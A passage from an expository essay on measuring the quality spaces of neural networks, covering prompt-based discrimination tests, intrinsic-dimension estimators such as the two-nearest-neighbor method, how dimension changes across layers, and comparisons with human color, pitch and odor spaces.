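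The argument from animal training is harder to answer, because a trainer may be unable to tell whether she has attached a response to a difference the animal already perceived or taught it to perceive a new one. Shepard and Kannappan's network suggests how the two could differ, since changing its read-out doesn't affect the hidden layer, while changing the hidden weights reshapes it. But counting every difference that a new read-out could exploit would make almost all inputs discriminable, as it did with probes. Treating the kernel as a description of how the space might change is more consistent with a theory of present discriminations, though even that description is incomplete without the training method.

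### Learning within a prompt

Researchers can teach a language model a response without changing its weights. They could write in a prompt that a certain shade of scarlet is a "blick", an invented word, and then ask whether other shades are blicks too. The probabilities the model gives to "yes" for a range of shades would form a generalization gradient.

This avoids the kernel's main weaknesses. The gradient consists entirely of answers to prompts, so two models that answer every prompt the same way must generalize the same way, regardless of how their units are scaled. There is also no training method to choose. Because the weights stay the same, whatever the model does with the new word is something it can already do.

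Still, the gradient would not be a map of the model's quality space, for the reason Shepard gave. The model might be nearly certain that crimson is a blick and still tell crimson from scarlet every time. The gradient would also depend on what the word seems to mean. If the prompt says that scarlet berries are blicks and that blicks are poisonous, the model might extend the word to dark purple berries. If it says that blick is the name of a paint, the model might not extend it even to crimson. The shades would be equally easy to tell apart in both cases.

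The animal trainer's method applies to language models better than the gradient does. The researcher can add to the prompt that crimson is not a blick, just as Shepard and Kannappan withheld reinforcement for tone 9, and then test the model on new examples of both shades. If it sorts them better than chance, it can discriminate between them. The researcher could find a JND by repeating the test with shades that are more and more alike. A failure would be weaker evidence, because language models sometimes can't apply what they learned from a prompt to a new task. The method also works only for networks that can learn from their input, which excludes the network in the worked example and ordinary image classifiers.

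## How many dimensions the space has

Human color space has three dimensions. The number of dimensions in a network's space depends on what we count, because at least three numbers could be called the dimension of a layer.

- The number of units is the length of the activation, which an engineer fixes before training.
- The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally.
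- The number of discriminating directions is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the activation makes a detectable difference to the network's answers.

The network in the worked example has two hidden units. Three stimuli are too few to have an intrinsic dimension, so suppose we add many more, whose activations fill the rectangle that has A, B and C at three of its corners. The activations then vary in two directions, so their intrinsic dimension is two. The network's answers change only with the first unit's activation, so there is one discriminating direction. If discriminations define the quality space, this network's quality space has only one dimension.

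The gap between the number of units in a layer and the intrinsic dimension of its activations is much wider in large networks. *Twins* (2026) reports that the activations of SigLIP, an image encoder, have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 in a layer of 768 units.

Bending a shape also doesn't change its intrinsic dimension. A sheet of paper rolled into a spiral takes up three dimensions, but an ant on it can move in only two. A ring of hues needs a plane to hold it, but its intrinsic dimension is one.

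### The two-nearest-neighbor method

Researchers have to estimate intrinsic dimension from a sample of activations. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular method that uses only each point's two nearest neighbors.

1. Compute the distances between all pairs of points.
2. For each point, find the distance *r*₁ to its nearest neighbor and the distance *r*₂ to its second nearest.
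3. Divide them to get the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁.
4. Sort the ratios, and for each one find *F*(μ), the share of points whose ratio is no larger.
5. Plot −log(1 − *F*(μ)) against log μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

Like the test that Robinson and colleagues ran on word embeddings, the method relies on how volume grows with distance. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, and suppose *r*₂ is 1 unit. If the points nearby are evenly spread, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere within that radius. The share of that region within half a unit of the point is a half on a line, a quarter on a flat sheet and an eighth in three dimensions, so *r*₂ is more than twice *r*₁ for that share of the points. In *d* dimensions, the share of points with a ratio *r*₂/*r*₁ above μ is μ^(−*d*),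 so plotting the negative logarithm of the share against log μ gives a straight line with slope *d*.

*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut for finding the dimension by dividing log 2 by the logarithm of the median ratio. A median of 2 means one dimension, 1.41 means two, 1.07 means ten and 1.007 means a hundred. The ratios approach 1 as the dimension rises, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart.

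Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet and estimated 2.01 dimensions. They discard the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can change the slope of the fitted line. For one 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, discarding these points raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

### How the distance, the sample and the noise affect the estimate

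The estimated number of dimensions depends on the distance measure the researcher chose. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor makes the measured dimension one, whatever it was before.

In the worked network, suppose 1,000 stimuli fill the rectangle evenly. We can divide the first unit's values by 100,000 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100,000 without changing any answer. The estimated intrinsic dimension would then fall from about two to about one, and the remaining dimension would be the second unit's, which doesn't affect the answers. The true intrinsic dimension would still be two, and a large enough sample would show this, but with any realistic sample the estimate fails the rewriting test.

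The choice of distance doesn't always matter this much. Facco and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions in the set of shapes that a small RNA molecule takes as it moves, and got about 9.5 and 8.5 with two quite different distances.

The estimated dimension also depends on the size of the sample, especially when the data are noisy. Facco and colleagues generated 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 of the points, the estimate was 2. With more, it rose, because the nearest neighbors were so close together that noise made up much of the distance between them. With very few, it fell towards 1, since any two points lie on a line. To guard against these effects, researchers usually repeat the estimate on samples of different sizes and look for a range where it is stable. For images of handwritten 2s, the estimate was stable at 13.4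 for samples of 300 to 500, while the full set of 1,032 gave a higher figure.

Another precaution is to use more distant neighbors. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version called Gride that is more robust to noise and can compare, for example, the 32nd and 64th neighbors.

Filling a space evenly takes more points as its dimension grows, so a sample that is too small makes a high-dimensional space look lower-dimensional than it is. The two-neighbor method is accurate up to about 20 dimensions, and researchers treat larger estimates as lower bounds.

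### From layer to layer

In the classic study of image networks, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied the two-neighbor method to 14 image classifiers. The estimated dimension generally rose over the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120 between 20 and 40 percent of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, which had between 512 and 4,096 units, it was about 12 to 25. Networks with a lower estimate there made fewer mistakes on new photographs (the correlation between the estimate and the error rate was 0.94). Untrained networks showed no such rise and fall.

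To explain the rise, Ansuini and colleagues added a large random amount of brightness to each image of a handwritten digit, the same amount for every pixel. The images could now vary in one more way, but the estimate for the raw images fell from about 13 to 3, because brightness dominated the distances between images. In a network trained on these images, the estimate rose in the early layers and then fell, as in the large classifiers. They suggest that early layers remove such differences, which are irrelevant to the labels, so the estimate then reflects the other directions in which the images vary.

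They also expect the output layer to need at least about ten dimensions for 1,000 categories, because ten yes-or-no dimensions allow 1,024 combinations. That assumes each dimension takes only two values. A thousand categories could be placed at a thousand points around a circle in two dimensions, and a read-out could still identify each one.

In language models, the dimension similarly rises and then falls across layers. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, gave 20-word passages to five models with 4,096 units per layer and used Gride to estimate the dimension of the states at the last word. The estimates were on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than the number of units. In four of the models, a phase of high dimension began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT,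 it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. For passages with shuffled words, the estimate stayed low throughout.

During this phase, probes for grammar and meaning reached roughly their best accuracy, while probes for sentence length got worse. Models that entered the phase earlier predicted text better. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model first forms an abstract representation of the text in this phase.

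Newer studies link the high-dimensional phase to brain activity. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that a layer's intrinsic dimension correlates with how well it predicts people's brain activity as they listen to language, at 0.72 for brain scans and 0.43 for electrodes on the brain's surface. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used image captions to predict activity in visual areas, and found that two models did best just after their last high-dimensional phase. These results help locate the layers that most resemble the brain, but they don't establish how many dimensions a model can discriminate.

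### Whether the rise is real

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these estimates don't track the true dimension. Almost every component of a standard network can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. A function with this limit can't spread a line into a sheet, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, although the estimates do. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) notes a similar conflict between the findings of Ansuini and colleagues and a theorem that the rank of a network's representations can't rise with depth.

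In a language model, the space's true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts and any countable set of points has dimension zero.

Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates instead closely follow the entropy measure that Skean and colleagues used, which describes how evenly variance is spread across directions. This explains why stretching one direction changes the estimate so much.

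Their argument is convincing about the true dimension, which mathematicians define at an infinitely fine scale. But no perceiver discriminates at that scale, and a definition that gives every language model a dimension of zero doesn't help describe a quality space. At a coarser scale, a layer can add dimensions by enlarging differences that were too small to matter. The scale of the estimates depends on how many stimuli the researcher used, but in a quality space it should be the just-noticeable difference (JND). A peak estimate of 120 dimensions in an image classifier is therefore not evidence of a quality space with 120 dimensions.

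### Counting the directions that change the answers

The pullback metric *G*, derived from Fisher information, gives the right scale because it measures a small step in a layer by its effect on the network's answers. The rank of *G* is the number of independent directions that have nonzero length under it.

In the worked network, *G* has a single nonzero entry at every activation, so its rank is one. Rescaling a unit changes the size of its entry but can't make it zero, and deleting the unused unit removes only a direction of zero length. The rank therefore passes the rewriting test.

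The rank can't exceed the number of possible answers minus one, because the probabilities must add up to one. A network that answers a single yes-or-no question therefore has at most one discriminating direction, however many dimensions its layers have. To find more, the researcher should ask the network many questions about each stimulus and add up the metrics. Similarly, a person who says only "same" or "different" can reveal three dimensions of color by comparing each color with many others. If the network in the worked example also answers its second question, for which the score for "yes" is a quarter of the second unit's value, the rank rises to two.

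Almost no weight in a trained network is exactly zero, so the exact rank will usually be as high as the number of units and answers allows. The same problem arises with an observer who reads exact probabilities. A more useful effective rank counts only directions along which nearby stimuli differ by at least one just-noticeable difference (JND), and leaves out directions in which only artificial activations vary.

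Suppose the network in the worked example answers both questions 100 times for each stimulus, and the stimuli around any location differ from it by up to 1 on each unit.

| Location in the hidden layer | JND along the first unit | JND along the second unit | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0.22 | 0.77 | 2 |
| B (1, 9) | 0.22 | 1.30 | 1 |
| D (6, 1) | 1.92 | 0.77 | 1 |
| An added stimulus (6, 9) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

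The effective rank varies because the network is nearly certain of its answer to the first question at D and fairly certain of its answer to the second at B. At (6, 9) it is confident of both answers, and an observer couldn't tell the stimulus from any of its neighbors. With 10,000 answers to each question, every JND would be a tenth as large and the effective rank would be two at all four locations.

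A space can have different numbers of dimensions in different places, as human color space does. It has three dimensions in good light, but in very dim light people can't tell hues apart and see only differences between lighter and darker.

Another way to count dimensions behaviorally is to compress activations. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) passes a layer's activations through a narrow bottleneck, returns the result to the network, and looks for the smallest width that preserves classification accuracy.

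Compression also shows that the intrinsic dimension can be a poor guide to how many dimensions a network uses. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 19 for a 512-unit layer of an image classifier. Compressing the layer to 19 dimensions lowered accuracy on 100 categories from 83.4 to 77.0 percent. For a face-recognition network with an estimated intrinsic dimension of 16, compression lowered the share of matching faces recognized from 71 to 60 percent, at a false-match rate of 0.1 percent. Either the estimates were too low or the compression, which was itself done by a trained network, lost more than it had to. Accuracy measures only recognition, so it can miss a loss of fine discriminations.

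### Human dimensions

The three dimensions of color come from discrimination, but many other human figures come from judgments of similarity, which can give a different number.

Paßler and Doerig mention a model by Shepard that arranges pitches along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. Notes an octave apart sound alike, so the model puts them directly above one another, which takes three dimensions. But if we go up from a low tone one just-noticeable difference (JND) at a time, the tones form a single row. Measured by discrimination, pitch therefore has one dimension, which is also the intrinsic dimension of the helix.

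Paßler and Doerig describe the number of dimensions in odor space as still controversial, citing a 2014 paper by Bushdid and colleagues and a 2015 paper by Meister. In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning proposed a prism-shaped space with six primary odors at its corners. According to Paßler and Doerig, he based the six on descriptions that he and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. He then had people arrange unlabeled odors in rows by similarity, but a later critic objected that he had no statistical evidence for the number six. So there is no agreed human figure to compare with that of a network that classifies smells.

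We shouldn't compare the 12 to 25 dimensions of an image classifier's last hidden layer with the three dimensions of color, because photographs also differ in shape, texture, position and lighting. Even within vision, Young and colleagues give size, shape and location their own quality spaces. The classifier's figure also measures how its activations spread, not which differences it can discriminate. A fair comparison would use patches that differ only in color and count the dimensions along which the network can discriminate them.

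Even in this test, the network can't have more than three dimensions for uniform patches, because an ordinary color image stores only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Engineers chose three numbers because human eyes have three types of color sensor, so a result of three would be only weak evidence that the network's color vision is like ours.

A result of two dimensions would be more informative. The network might distinguish hues and degrees of vividness but ignore brightness. If the researcher had asked enough different questions to rule out a fault in the test, this would show that the network merges colors that we distinguish. People who lack one type of cone cell also have two dimensions of color, and we don't conclude that they have no color qualities. A network with a camera that recorded more bands of light could have four or more dimensions, as some birds probably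 do, and would then make distinctions that we can't.

A network's quality space could also have as many dimensions as a person's but differ in which qualities are close to each other. For example, a network could have exactly three dimensions of color and still distinguish crimson from scarlet more easily than crimson from green.
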